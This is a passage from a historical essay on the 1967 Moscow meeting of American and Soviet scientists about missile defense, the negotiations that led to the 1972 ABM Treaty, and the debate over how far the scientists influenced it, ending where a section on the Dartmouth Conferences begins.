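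The disagreement mattered because the Soviet Union could hope to slow the American MIRV program by limiting its own defenses only if the program was a reaction to Soviet interceptors. If the United States was going to build MIRVs anyway, the Soviet Union would give up its defenses and still face the extra warheads.

The two sides also argued about mobile land-based missiles, which the Soviets had recently shown in public. Rathjens said that the United States could not be sure how many there were and would almost certainly overreact. He had heard that they might be a Soviet reaction to American missile defense, and asked whether this was true. The record contains no answer. After the coffee break, Kapitsa asked how these missiles differed from Polaris, the American submarine missile, which Americans had praised for years as a good weapon because an enemy could not find and destroy it.

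Rathjens replied that submarines were large and could be counted while they were being built. Wiesner said that a "sausage factory" turning out mobile missiles would create great uncertainty. Their answer was reasonable, but Kapitsa had found a weakness in the American case. Mobility helps a missile survive a first strike but also makes it harder to count, and a rival that cannot count such missiles may build more of its own.

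### Real apprehensions

On the third day Ruina asked the Soviets to say which technical developments worried them, in return for the Americans' having tried to say clearly what unsettled them about missile defenses, multiple warheads and mobile missiles. He proposed that the two sides go through the strategic systems one by one, in detail, and tell each other their "real apprehensions," so that neither would have to fear that the other had, or was developing, a first-strike capability.

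Ruina had asked about Soviet fears, but Kapitsa, who spoke next, talked about American weakness. He said the great power failure in the eastern United States had shown how one failure in a key place could disable a highly developed society. A bomb in a vital spot would be like a knife in the heart, he said, while the same bomb elsewhere might only wound. He concluded that the United States was more vulnerable than less developed countries, and Doty agreed.

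Rathjens then made the request more specific, giving three examples of Soviet systems whose purpose Americans did not understand. The first was the Tallinn line, the defensive system that the Soviets were building away from Moscow. He asked whether it was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both, and said that without a clear answer the United States would probably react as if it were meant to stop both. He also asked where the Soviet missile buildup would stop, and whether its goal was equality or a first-strike capability. Finally, he asked about missiles that would travel part of the way to their targets in orbit. To an American, he said, they looked like weapons for hitting air bases, which again suggested a first strike. Officials had raised all three subjects at the Washington briefing, and the notes from it describe the orbital weapons in almost the same words.

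He ended by appealing for information but did not get it. Shchukin asked how far ABM systems would have to be reduced so that nobody could use them offensively. Shchukin had also raised this on the first day, when he said that a country might abolish its offensive missiles but keep interceptors that could serve the same purpose. Wiesner had agreed that interceptors could conceivably be converted in this way, and that very low limits would therefore require inspection. This was one of the few technical worries that a Soviet participant with access to military secrets expressed at the meeting. It concerned a distant stage of disarmament and revealed nothing about existing Soviet forces.

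Kapitsa came closer to what Ruina wanted. He said the two countries were in an unequal position because American bases equipped with rockets surrounded the Soviet Union, and he named Lebanon and Spain. Several Americans told him that there were no missiles at their foreign bases. Kapitsa replied that there were planes, which could carry nuclear weapons, and reminded them of the American bomb that had gone missing in Spain. Wiesner thought planes were the least serious concern, but Ruina was pleased. He said this was exactly the kind of thing they should discuss, together with what the Americans had said about orbital weapons.

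Kapitsa's mistake suggests that the lack of detail may have been partly because some of the Soviet scientists did not know much about either side's forces. When Millionshchikov said later that day that "our information is also too thin," he may have meant it literally. Shchukin and the silent officers must have known much more, but they had strong reasons to keep it to themselves.

An honest answer about Soviet defenses might have calmed the Americans. Keeny had already judged the system around Moscow to be weak, and a Soviet general who confirmed this would have taken an argument away from American supporters of missile defense. But he would also have been telling the enemy, in front of a KGB colonel, that Moscow was almost undefended. Saying that the Tallinn line was meant to stop bombers would have meant admitting that it could not stop missiles.

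The exchange was also lopsided because the Americans gave away little that was secret, while asking the Soviets for the kind of information that Soviet citizens could not publish. Rathjens pointed out that public debate in the United States had already revealed a lot about American weapons, and Doty handed out copies of the speech in which McNamara had announced the American system.

Wiesner said that he and Ruina had both opposed missile defense when advising the American government, and that he had written a magazine article challenging its decision to deploy. As an engineer, he said, he would much rather have the job of building an offense to confuse the other side's defense than of building an effective defense. Long said that if he were a Soviet citizen, he would want to know the nature, size and purpose of the American system, and that he had the same questions about the Soviet one.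 If Moscow did not answer them, he said, American military leaders would find an attentive audience when they argued that the country should act on its worst fears.

Doty's attempt to discuss numbers was also unsuccessful. He said the United States was open about having roughly 2,200 missiles and bombers and about what its light ABM system would look like. He asked whether the Soviet Union would stop at a corresponding level if the United States stayed at that one. Millionshchikov said he preferred to take a more general view. He said reductions were mainly a matter of confidence, and spoke of Soviet pride in Kosygin's mediation between India and Pakistan at Tashkent. Wiesner replied that nobody could responsibly base military security on trust alone.

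### Germany and Vietnam

The Soviets were much more forthcoming about political fears. On the first day they and the Americans discussed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was then being negotiated to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The two governments disagreed about whether the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect the nuclear plants of West Germany and its neighbors, or the Europeans should go on inspecting one another.

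Vasily Emelyanov, who had long worked on the Soviet nuclear program, believed that West Germany wanted no outside control at all. He said it was building reactors and no one knew what would come next. When Blagonravov returned to the subject on the third day, he said the German desire for nuclear weapons "terrifies us," which was stronger language than anyone on the Soviet side used about any American weapon.

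Vietnam took up all of the second day's session, which began at five in the afternoon, and part of the following morning. Millionshchikov asked when the United States would end the war. He said he had not met a single scientist in any country who thought it morally or politically justified. Much of the discussion that followed was angry, but the Soviet participants also worried that the war would spread. Arbatov feared that the Americans would carry it into Cambodia, Laos or North Vietnam. Khvostov thought the coming American election and the fighting might reinforce each other and lead to a wider war, and Millionshchikov warned that local wars could grow to involve the entire world.

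Kissinger answered most of the questions. He explained why the president feared that North Vietnam would send more troops south if the bombing stopped, and suggested that both sides could save face by using an intermediary they trusted. The intermediary could declare its understanding that an end to the bombing would lead to negotiations and no increase in infiltration, while the United States could tell the intermediary privately that the halt was unconditional. Kissinger and his colleagues hoped that the Soviet Union might be the intermediary, but Millionshchikov said that the real issue was American aggression.

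This was the most detailed exchange of the three days. Arbatov distinguished several forms that a bombing halt might take, and Kissinger told him what was wrong with each. Millionshchikov was impressed enough to suggest that the group might analyze the arms race in the same way. But he had said on the first day that he personally could not imagine any arms agreement while one side was acting in a way that could lead to a military confrontation.

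It is hard to tell how much Vietnam was the obstacle and how much it was an excuse. The Soviet participants' feelings about the war seem real, and Vinogradov, a geochemist, said he had to restrain himself. But Doty pointed out that the two governments had negotiated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the war, and asked the Soviets why limits on missiles should be different. According to the record, after a long pause Millionshchikov said that he was running through the list of questions in his mind, and changed the subject.

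### When is a defense thin?

The argument about thin defenses began when Wiesner asked Millionshchikov whether he had meant to put the subject on the agenda. Millionshchikov said he had, and that it needed some clarification. Doty then asked whether those who had developed missile defense first, meaning the Soviets, had thought about its effect on the minimum umbrella. He suggested that a defense would create so much uncertainty that nobody would trust a small deterrent, so nobody would reduce their forces.

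Artsimovich answered that the Soviets made no distinction between thin and thick ABM systems. He said that perhaps the people who had introduced the distinction should have given it some thought. Doty responded by reading out the agenda, in which Millionshchikov had proposed keeping ABM systems thin.

Doty then proposed allowing each side the same number of interceptors and radars, few enough not to upset the balance. Wiesner thought agreement was possible if both sides kept their defenses small relative to their offensive forces, so that the defenses would work only against minor nuclear powers. Kapitsa suggested calling this a "mini-system." Millionshchikov said that an absolutely thick defense was inconceivable, so in a sense every system was relatively thin.

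Then Shchukin made the sharpest objection of the meeting. He said the Americans seemed to be calling a system thin if it did not affect the ratio of offense to defense. Such a system, he said, would be a "cobweb" that gave no protection against a missile attack and would get them nowhere. He added that a defense directed against third parties was bound to be ambiguous. Ruina proposed that they speak of "limited" defenses instead, and Millionshchikov replied that all systems were limited.

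The problem was that whether a shield counted as thin depended on how many warheads it faced. A shield that could stop 50 warheads would make little difference against 1,000. But if the two governments then agreed to keep only 100 single-warhead missiles each, the lower end of what Wiesner had once suggested for a minimum deterrent, the same shield could stop half of the rival's force. The thin defense would have become a thick one without any new interceptors.

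Two items on the Soviet agenda therefore conflicted, because the smaller the umbrella, the fewer interceptors either side could safely keep. Wiesner had made a similar point on the first day, when he said that missile defense would be extremely unsettling if both sides had only a minimum deterrent. He thought it might become useful again if they had no missiles at all, since it could deal with the few that a cheat might build in secret. Nobody at the meeting could say how far the large forces of 1967 could be cut before missile defense became this unsettling.

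The United States had considered short-range interceptors that would protect missile sites but not cities, and Rathjens asked whether an agreement should allow them. Doty thought they were a prime example of a second-strike weapon. Rathjens was not sure that anyone could tell such a system from one that defended a wider area, and Shchukin said the group should consider both kinds.

The most obvious Soviet fear about the American system was that its real target was the Soviet Union. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting*, officials at the Washington briefing knew that individual Soviets had been saying in private that this might be so. No Soviet participant said it outright in Moscow. Shchukin came closest, with his remark about ambiguity and when he asked earlier whether the limited American system would stay limited. The thin-defense dispute was partly about this fear, and it might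 have gone further if someone had stated the fear openly.

### The list of questions

Late on the third day, the scientists tried to agree on what to study next. Ruina wanted to start from Rathjens's list, which included the need to clarify Soviet intentions. Wiesner objected, and Long suggested that they ask about the components of the strategic balance instead. The Americans dropped Ruina's request, at least for the time being.

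Doty and Millionshchikov later revised the list into eleven questions, with a supplementary one about the effect of other nuclear powers. The first two were whether the countries could find mutually acceptable limits on ABM defenses, and how such defenses related to offensive missiles. Another was whether both could agree to have only enough weapons for a second strike. Others covered technical improvements, the difference between defending cities and defending missile sites, what the countries could limit without inspection inside either one, and what numbers and units an agreement would use. The tenth, which Shchukin had suggested with Vietnam in mind, was what the situation should be for starting discussions.

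The Soviets had thus agreed to study the main American concern, in a document that their delegation leader had helped to write. But the list omitted the Tallinn line, the Soviet buildup and American bases. Orbital and mobile weapons remained under consideration only because the group had agreed that Wiesner's memorandum covered them by implication. The questions all concerned a possible agreement rather than either side's fears.

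Written questions had worked well for this purpose. Millionshchikov said he was glad that the memorandum contained questions and no categorical answers, because if he recommended its ideas to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to be unable to answer. Questions gave him something to study and perhaps take to the leadership. They also let Khvostov state a preference and a private opinion on inspection without negotiating. They did not bring out fears, which emerged mostly when someone was annoyed or defending his country, as Kapitsa was over the bases.

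Privacy gave the Soviet participants only limited freedom to speak frankly. At the end, Millionshchikov asked everyone not to talk to the press and asked the Americans to describe their trip as a purely scientific visit. This protected the Soviets from publicity, but the listeners most dangerous to them were already in the room. Some of the franker remarks were made away from the table. At lunch on the first day, Khvostov told Kissinger he thought the Soviets would be flexible on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and during a coffee break another Soviet participant said both sides understood they would not bomb each other.

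Doty said the small bilateral format had been far more productive than larger meetings, and Millionshchikov agreed. Ruina thought even this group might be too big. Ideally, he said, a few people would work things out together at a blackboard. That was unlikely with seventeen participants and a row of officials behind them.

Millionshchikov would not set a date for another meeting. The invitation had mentioned a larger one in June 1968, but the next bilateral session listed in the archive guide of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences took place in October 1969. In between, Doty and his colleagues sent letters and cables, including one cable that four of them sent to Millionshchikov on September 1, 1968, less than two weeks after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia.

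Rathjens did not come to believe that the two countries agreed about missile defense. Before the official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in 1969, he and Kistiakowsky argued that the two governments would have grave difficulty finding common ground because their basic assumptions differed so much, according to Time's *Arms Control*. They singled out the difference over how to distinguish offensive from defensive forces.

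## The ABM Treaty of 1972 and the scientists' part in it

In May 1972, less than four and a half years after the Moscow meeting, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty that left each country with almost no missile defense. Kissinger, who had debated bombing halts with the Soviets at that meeting, had arranged part of the deal in private talks with the Soviet ambassador. In September Millionshchikov listed the treaty among the achievements of Pugwash. He had some reason to do so, since the treaty did roughly what the Americans had proposed at Udaipur, but both governments also had other reasons to sign it.

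### From Glassboro to Safeguard

In March 1967 the Soviet premier, Kosygin, told the British that his government had not made a final decision about anti-missile systems, according to a record of the conversation from the National Security Archive (1967). But he was still offended by the American argument against them. He said Johnson and McNamara seemed to be asking why build such systems when offensive weapons were cheaper, and he called this "obscurantism and misanthropy."

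President Johnson tried to change Kosygin's mind in June, when they met at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. According to Benjamin Read's summary of the talks, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, Kosygin complained that the Americans took a commercial approach to the problem. Johnson said he wanted to discuss offensive weapons as well as defenses, and Kosygin replied that he was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper. Over lunch, McNamara then explained to Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive describes as "bemused," why missile defenses were destabilizing.

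A Soviet diplomat later told an American that the lunch had been a mistake. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two of them spoke privately. In the same conversation, which the National Security Archive has published, the diplomat said there had been a long debate inside the Soviet government. He found it hard to argue his side because opponents of an agreement could raise technical arguments that a diplomat could not dispute. The American took these opponents to be the military.

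McNamara also lost the argument at home. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) explains that Johnson feared the Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election, and pushed McNamara into a compromise. In his San Francisco speech in September 1967, McNamara argued against a large system aimed at Soviet missiles and endorsed a thin one aimed at Chinese missiles. Ten of the fifteen sites for this system, called Sentinel, were in major urban areas. Critics said that the interceptors, which the Soviet Union would want to destroy, would turn the cities into "megaton magnets."

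Nixon's administration halted Sentinel in February 1969 and announced a replacement, Safeguard, in March. Safeguard used much the same technology, but the first of its twelve planned sites would protect fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based deterrent. One of Nixon's advisers estimated that the Senate would reject the plan by 58 votes to 42.

That month outside scientists began to testify before Congress, which had traditionally relied on the Pentagon and other government experts for advice about weapons. The leading opponents of Safeguard included all the former presidential science advisers, as well as Ruina and Rathjens. Three of the seven Americans who had gone to Moscow in 1967 now publicly opposed their government's missile defense. The administration looked for scientists who would support it, and Kissinger sent a colleague a memo titled "List of Scientists Who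 Have Unbiased Views on the ABM," with some names of people who "probably favor the ABM." In August the Senate split 50 to 50 in a key vote, and Vice President Agnew saved Safeguard by breaking the tie.

### A bargain over two capitals

The official Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern there that ABM systems were destabilizing. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified papers to show that the White House did not take this to mean the Soviets would give up most of their ABM systems. In January 1970 Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets most likely wanted a limited system against attacks by other countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

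In April the Americans offered to let each country defend only its capital. Their reasons are unclear, but Burr suggests that Nixon and Kissinger may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have made it easier to get money for Safeguard. The Soviets were interested, however, and in August they strongly reaffirmed that they wanted this arrangement.

Soviet acceptance of the American proposal was awkward for the White House, which was asking Congress for Safeguard sites in North Dakota and Montana that the proposal would prohibit. It had not yet asked for a site in Washington, D.C. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird worried that news of the Soviet position would leak and weaken support for Safeguard in Congress.

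The Americans then spent more than a year trying to withdraw their own offer. In March 1971 they proposed that the United States should have four sites to protect its missiles while the Soviet Union kept only the one around Moscow. The Soviets thought this absurd and asked why the Americans would not stick with defending the capitals. The Americans reduced their demand to three sites and then to two. In August Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites." He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had requested them from Congress and because they put pressure on the Soviets.

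Talks on offensive weapons had stalled, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether an agreement should cover American nuclear forces based in Europe. Kissinger tried to get around this through private talks with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On January 9, 1971, he told Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement on certain conditions, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Senior American national security officials did not know about these private talks. When Semenov raised a similar idea with the official American delegation in May, Kissinger angrily accused Dobrynin of bad faith. He seems to have feared that the delegation would get the credit instead of Nixon. On May 20 Nixon announced that the two countries would work out an ABM agreement along with some limits on offensive weapons.

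In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger calls this channel the main venue for relations between the two countries from 1971. Burr gives more credit to the delegations, which negotiated the treaty article by article.

The treaty allowed each country two ABM sites, one around its capital and one at a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It prohibited nationwide defenses and any ABM system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It also prohibited giving antiaircraft missiles the ability to stop ballistic missiles, a ban that would have covered the American worry about the Tallinn line. Each side would use its own satellites and other technical means to check the other's compliance, without inspections on the other's territory. A separate interim agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years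 but did not limit MIRVs. In 1974 the two countries agreed to keep only one ABM site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota, which it shut down early in 1976, a few months after declaring it operational.

### The scientists' access to the leadership

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the most thorough case for the scientists' influence. Rani, who examined his evidence in her 2022 case study, laid out his argument in three steps: American scientists persuaded influential Soviet scientists that missile defense was dangerous, the Soviet scientists passed the concern on to their political leaders, and the leaders agreed to limit missile defense because of it.

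Rani thought there was strong evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds, but most of it is about Millionshchikov. She inferred from his case that others had probably changed their minds too. That is a rather large inference, because he led the delegation and probably had more contact with the Americans than most of his colleagues.

In 1983 a group of Soviet scientists wrote to the Federation of American Scientists about missile defense. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, they recalled in the letter that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that such defenses were futile and counterproductive. But the Soviet scientists were appealing to the Americans for support and had good reason to give them generous credit.

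Rani found only weak evidence that the Soviet scientists needed the meetings to change their minds. They could read the argument for limiting defenses in American journals, but she thinks it was less persuasive there because Americans were writing about American interests. In person, an American they had come to trust could explain why limits were good for the Soviet Union, and could try again if the first attempt failed.

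Soviet scientists had ways to reach the leadership. Evangelista points out that respect for scientists gave them privileged access in the Soviet Union, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. Rani reports that Pugwash participants had personal and institutional connections to Brezhnev, Kosygin and members of the government's commission on arms control. The president of the Academy of Sciences, who would have discussed arms control with them, argued for deterrence at an important meeting about offensive forces.

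The party also monitored Pugwash. Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995) cites Central Committee files from 1957 and 1960 on whether Soviet scientists should take part in proposed meetings, but those files concern nuclear testing. On missile defense, Rani found very limited evidence that any scientist appealed directly to the leaders, and Evangelista told Spencer in 1994 that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Because Soviet policy making was so secretive, Rani does not take the lack of documents as a sign that no such conversations happened. But that secrecy also makes it impossible to know what a scientist told Brezhnev, or whether Brezhnev paid attention.

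The clearest account of Soviet scientists stopping a missile defense program is Evgeny Velikhov's, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989), and it has little to do with strategic stability. In the late 1960s some Soviet scientists wanted to destroy warheads with lasers or beams of charged particles. Artsimovich led the opposition, but the work went ahead and ran into severe difficulties. Yuli Khariton, a senior figure in the nuclear weapons program, then insisted on a frank written critique for the government. The critique ended the program around the time of the treaty. Artsimovich also helped defeat a 1969 proposal for particle-beam weapons in space.

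Velikhov later took over both Artsimovich's and Millionshchikov's posts, and he was writing as an advocate of disarmament, so his account may flatter the scientists. Still, it shows how physicists could answer the military's technical arguments, which the Soviet diplomat had been unable to do. But they seem to have won by showing that the weapons would not work, which they could have learned without meeting any Americans.

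Leaders could also get technical advice from their own officials. Savel'yev and Detinov based their insider's history of Soviet arms control decisions mainly on their own experience. Detinov, a general, had belonged to a small group of officials that evolved into the "Big Five," the interagency body that prepared Soviet negotiating positions. The Pugwash scientists' advice had to compete with that of officials like him, who worked on the negotiations every day.

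### What the Soviet leaders believed

Kosygin's anger in 1967 suggests that Millionshchikov had not yet convinced him, even if Rotblat was right that Millionshchikov had accepted the American position by about 1965 and was arguing for it in Moscow. Kosygin may have been bargaining, or hiding his doubts about a system his country was already building. But he made the same moral objection that Millionshchikov had made at Udaipur, and it would have been odd to keep repeating it if he no longer believed it.

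By the end of 1969 Soviet negotiators were saying that missile defense could be destabilizing, and their government endorsed this reasoning in public and in private. Evangelista takes this as evidence that people who understood the argument had explained it to the leadership. The Soviets also proposed the treaty article that explicitly prohibited a nationwide defense, and the Americans readily accepted it.

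Rani is more cautious. She thinks the Soviets may have talked about stability without sharing the Americans' views on it, because the Americans talked about it and because it was an easy way to show that they were willing to negotiate.

The kind of defense the Soviets chose to keep also suggests that the argument had not fully convinced them. The paper at Udaipur had objected to defending cities, not missile bases, but the Soviets wanted to keep their defense of Moscow, the largest city in the country, and had little interest in defending missile fields. They may have cared more about protecting the government than the population. A more obvious attraction of the arrangement the two governments discussed in 1970 was that it would have let the Soviet Union keep the system it was building while stopping the United States from building the one it wanted.

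Soviet military strategy was also changing. Rani cites the political scientist David Holloway, who found that during the 1960s Soviet planning shifted away from striking first when an attack seemed imminent and toward ensuring that Soviet forces could retaliate. This would have made the argument against missile defense easier to accept, since a government that plans to strike first in a crisis has little reason to worry that defenses encourage striking first. But much of the pressure for the change came from the military, and Rani thinks Pugwash is much less likely to have decided this broader shift than to have tipped the balance on missile defense.

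Millionshchikov's list of achievements does not settle the matter. It comes from his 1972 assessment for the Academy of Sciences, which Evangelista found. In it, Millionshchikov also credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to the treaties on nuclear testing, nuclear proliferation, seabed weapons and biological weapons, and to the SALT agreement on offensive weapons. He wrote that governments had examined several of the movement's proposals and used them in working out agreements. He was claiming influence on most of the major arms agreements of the previous decade, but he had led the Soviet delegation himself and did not explain how any particular idea reached any particular leader.

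### Other reasons to sign

The strongest alternative explanation is that the Soviet leaders had stopped believing their own missile defense would work. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviets had significantly reduced their plans for defending Moscow. The agency thought they had probably recognized that an attacker could overwhelm the system or use up its interceptors. A leader who had reached this conclusion could give up most missile defense and lose almost nothing, whether or not he thought such defenses were dangerous.

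Evangelista believes there was still considerable optimism in Moscow about future defenses, and the laser program gives his view some support. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* notes that the head of one laser project had family ties at the highest level of Soviet power. The final agreement left room for research on ground-based lasers, which both governments wanted. But someone could easily have given up on interceptors and still had hopes for lasers, so this evidence does not show that the leaders thought they were giving up something valuable in 1972.

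Rani thinks the leaders would have accepted the limits anyway if their technical advisers were all pessimistic, but that the scientists' concerns about stability would have been crucial if serious optimism remained. She considers the two cases about equally likely.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the treaty. Evangelista lists the expense of the arms race among the factors that favored restraint, especially on the Soviet side. But a government can save money by not building a weapon, without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union also kept rapidly adding nuclear warheads after 1972, so it was hardly economizing on weapons in general.

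Improving relations with the United States gave the Soviets a better reason to want a treaty. According to Rani, Evangelista and another scholar, Kaufman, agree that Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted some kind of arms control success. She doubts that this alone would have made them give up a weapon they believed in. But it helps explain why the agreement was about missile defense, because the two sides were closest on that issue while their talks on offensive weapons were stuck.

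The military balance had also changed. At the time of Udaipur, the United States had a large lead in missiles, and the Soviets had good reason to suspect any agreement that would preserve it. By 1970 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles, and Evangelista lists this parity among the conditions that made cooperation possible. Some of the apparent change of mind could therefore have been the same Soviet calculation applied to a larger arsenal.

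American officials may have persuaded the Soviets directly. McNamara had explained the argument for limits to Kosygin at Glassboro, and the diplomat who found the lunch unconvincing was impressed by their private talk. Rani thinks that hearing the argument from officials before and during SALT probably contributed to Soviet support for limits. But she also argues that Soviet scientists had more reason to trust their American colleagues than Soviet leaders had to trust American officials. That helps explain how the scientists persuaded one another, but a Soviet leader still had to decide whether to believe the Soviet scientist who repeated the argument to him.

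Nixon and Kissinger thought that Safeguard itself would persuade the Soviets to reach an agreement. They knew it worried Moscow and hoped to trade it for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. But in January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides told him that, on a fairly conservative estimate, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense at all. They also warned that Congress might kill the program. If the Soviets had considered only what Safeguard could do at the time, they might have waited for the Senate to cancel it.

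But the Soviets had to think about what Safeguard could become. Nixon wanted them to worry that it would grow into a defense of the whole country, and some of his own officials supported it because it might. In 1969 Kissinger had told him that one group saw Safeguard as a first step toward greatly reducing the damage from a Soviet attack.

To sign the treaty, a Soviet leader needed to believe only that an American shield might threaten the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate, which any Soviet general could work out for himself. He did not have to accept the scientists' further claim that a Soviet shield would be bad for the Soviet Union too. He could think his own interceptors were harmless, or even useful, and still trade most of them away to stop a richer country from building a better system.

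This overlap makes the explanations hard to separate. If Soviet leaders feared Safeguard, the scientists may have given them a clearer idea of what to fear or told them what they already knew. The scientists were clearly needed only to persuade leaders who still expected Soviet defenses to work and were unwilling to trade them away just to stop the American ones.

### Washington's reasons

A May 1969 memorandum from Kissinger to Nixon shows that the fear had some basis. Kissinger wrote that prohibiting ABM systems was "probably not in our interest" because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president could be as resolute in a crisis if he expected greater Soviet retaliation. The scientists had told the Soviets that limiting missile defense would protect the Soviet deterrent, and Kissinger considered that same effect a disadvantage.

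By June 1972 Kissinger was defending the treaty to Congress, arguing that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to build offensive weapons. Burr describes how weak support in Congress for Safeguard, pressure from the State Department and the arms control agency, and the Soviet position had by then made sharp limits very hard to avoid. Kissinger could have supported the treaty for these reasons without changing his mind about Soviet retaliation.

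Historians also disagree about whether American leaders ever accepted mutual vulnerability. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters served disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time. People who wanted different things could therefore support the same limits. A researcher on arms control history, commenting on Rani's study, pointed her to work by Green and Long, and by Lieber and Press, on American nuclear policymakers who never accepted a stalemate and kept looking for an advantage.

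If they are right, the treaty is weak evidence that the two governments had come to share the scientists' ideas. The American scientists may even have given the Soviets too reassuring a picture of American intentions, since they were describing their own beliefs and their government was more divided.

American scientists had a more visible influence on their own government, which they could reach without going through a secretive foreign bureaucracy. Wiesner, Kistiakowsky and three other present or former government science advisers attended Johnson's meeting on missile defense in January 1967, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). Two years later, scientists like them helped weaken support in Congress for a program it had once demanded, and the program survived on a tied vote. That opposition made it harder for Nixon to hold out for more sites.

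This influence did not depend on Pugwash. Ruina and Rathjens would probably have opposed Safeguard even if they had never met a Soviet scientist. Senators had other reasons to oppose it, including angry constituents and doubts that the system would work. The meetings may have made some of the scientists more confident that Moscow would accept limits, though Rathjens remained doubtful.

### Helped, necessary or sufficient

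The scientists' discussions were not enough to produce the treaty, which required two and a half years of official negotiation, Kissinger's private channel and a Soviet government that wanted an agreement.

It is much harder to say whether the Pugwash discussions were necessary. When the arms control researcher asked Rani about this, she said she did not think they were necessary for the treaty. If they had any effect, she said, they were necessary for the Soviets to propose extensive limits and be enthusiastic about them. Without that enthusiasm, the Soviets might still have accepted an American proposal during bargaining, although she thought this unlikely. She added that she had not spent much time on the details of SALT.

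Those details weaken her case somewhat. The Americans proposed defending only the capitals, and the Soviets accepted when doing so meant giving up very little. Something like the bargaining she considered unlikely may therefore have taken place.

In giving even odds that the Soviets still believed in missile defense, she also assumed that the scientists delivered their message. If there was a three in four chance that they did, and a one in two chance that the message was crucial once delivered, the chance that they made the difference would be three in eight. These numbers are illustrative, but each uncertain step lowers the overall probability. Rani rated as weak the evidence that the scientists affected their government's position, yet she called the case a big win for Track II dialogue. Another reader asked how these judgments fit together.

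The claim that the scientists helped is much easier to defend. By the time SALT opened, several prominent Soviet scientists had been discussing missile defense with Americans for more than five years. Officials from the General Staff, the arms industry and the Foreign Ministry had attended three days of these discussions in 1967. When the Americans proposed strict limits in 1970, people in Moscow already knew why an American might sincerely want them, so they had less reason to suspect a trick. This could have made the Soviet acceptance quicker or firmer even if the leaders mainly wanted to stop Safeguard.

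The treaty may have changed little in the short run. Rani doubts that it did much to slow the growth of nuclear arsenals, or that either country would otherwise have built a large defense in the next few years. The American delegation had been more worried about the longer term. In the summer of 1971 its leader, Gerard Smith, appealed to Nixon to prohibit future kinds of missile defense as well, while Kissinger wanted to postpone the question because such systems would not be an operational problem until the 1980s. Nixon largely sided with Smith, so the treaty covered radars and interceptors and also prohibited weapons in space that did not yet exist.

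## The Dartmouth Conferences, 1960 to 1992

Participants in the Dartmouth Conferences were mostly more prominent than the scientists of Pugwash and SADS, but knew much less about missile defense. In July 1971, while the official delegations were still arguing over how many missile fields the United States could defend, two American senators, the chairman of the Chase Manhattan Bank and several former officials went to Kiev for the sixth conference. Four of the Americans then talked with Kosygin in the Kremlin for nearly two and a half hours. This was a rare chance for private visitors to discuss an ABM agreement with someone who could help approve one, but the Americans had come mainly to talk about trade, the environment and the United Nations.

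### Bankers, writers and senators

Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review, thought of the conference. George Sherry, a United Nations official who interpreted at the meetings, described how it began in an interview with Spencer (1992), *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group), 1992*. He said President Eisenhower gave his blessing just after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, because Eisenhower worried that the two countries had almost no communication. Eisenhower approached the president of Dartmouth College, which had the facilities. The Soviets hosted the second meeting in the Crimea.

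The organizers chose participants for their standing at home, and few were weapons experts. Frank Church, one of the two senators at Kiev, included a list of participants in *Interview with Kosygin*, his report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (Church 1971). The three Soviet co-chairmen were a writer, a cancer specialist and a political commentator for Pravda, the Communist Party's newspaper. The Americans included David Rockefeller of Chase Manhattan, a university president, a former chief of protocol and an expert on East-West trade. George Kistiakowsky, who had campaigned against Safeguard, was one of the few who knew the missile defense debate well. On the Soviet side, Georgi Arbatov had at least attended the 1967 Moscow meeting.

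Officials briefed the Americans before the meetings, and the Soviet participants reported to their leadership afterwards. Sherry said that both delegations informally told their foreign ministries what they had heard. He insisted that no American participants were officials, but conceded that some were "half officials." The Soviets were less strict and brought a deputy department chief from the State Planning Commission to the Kiev meeting.

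In Russian Peace and Democracy's *Harold Saunders (Dartmouth Group), 1992* (1992), Harold Saunders, a former American diplomat who joined in the early 1980s, explained how the later meetings worked. (The title has the wrong year, since he talks about events of 1993.) Unlike Pugwash, which drew scientists from many countries, Dartmouth was for Soviets and Americans only, and nobody could present a paper. Each side opened with a statement of perhaps ten minutes, and after that nobody spoke for more than four or five. Saunders thought that nobody listens at academic conferences because everyone is thinking about the paper they are about to give.

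The rule probably made for better conversation, but it was a drawback when the subject was technical. In 1967 Millionshchikov had been glad to have Wiesner's questions in writing. A participant who had only heard an argument about exchange ratios would have found it harder to defend to a general.

### Kiev, July 1971

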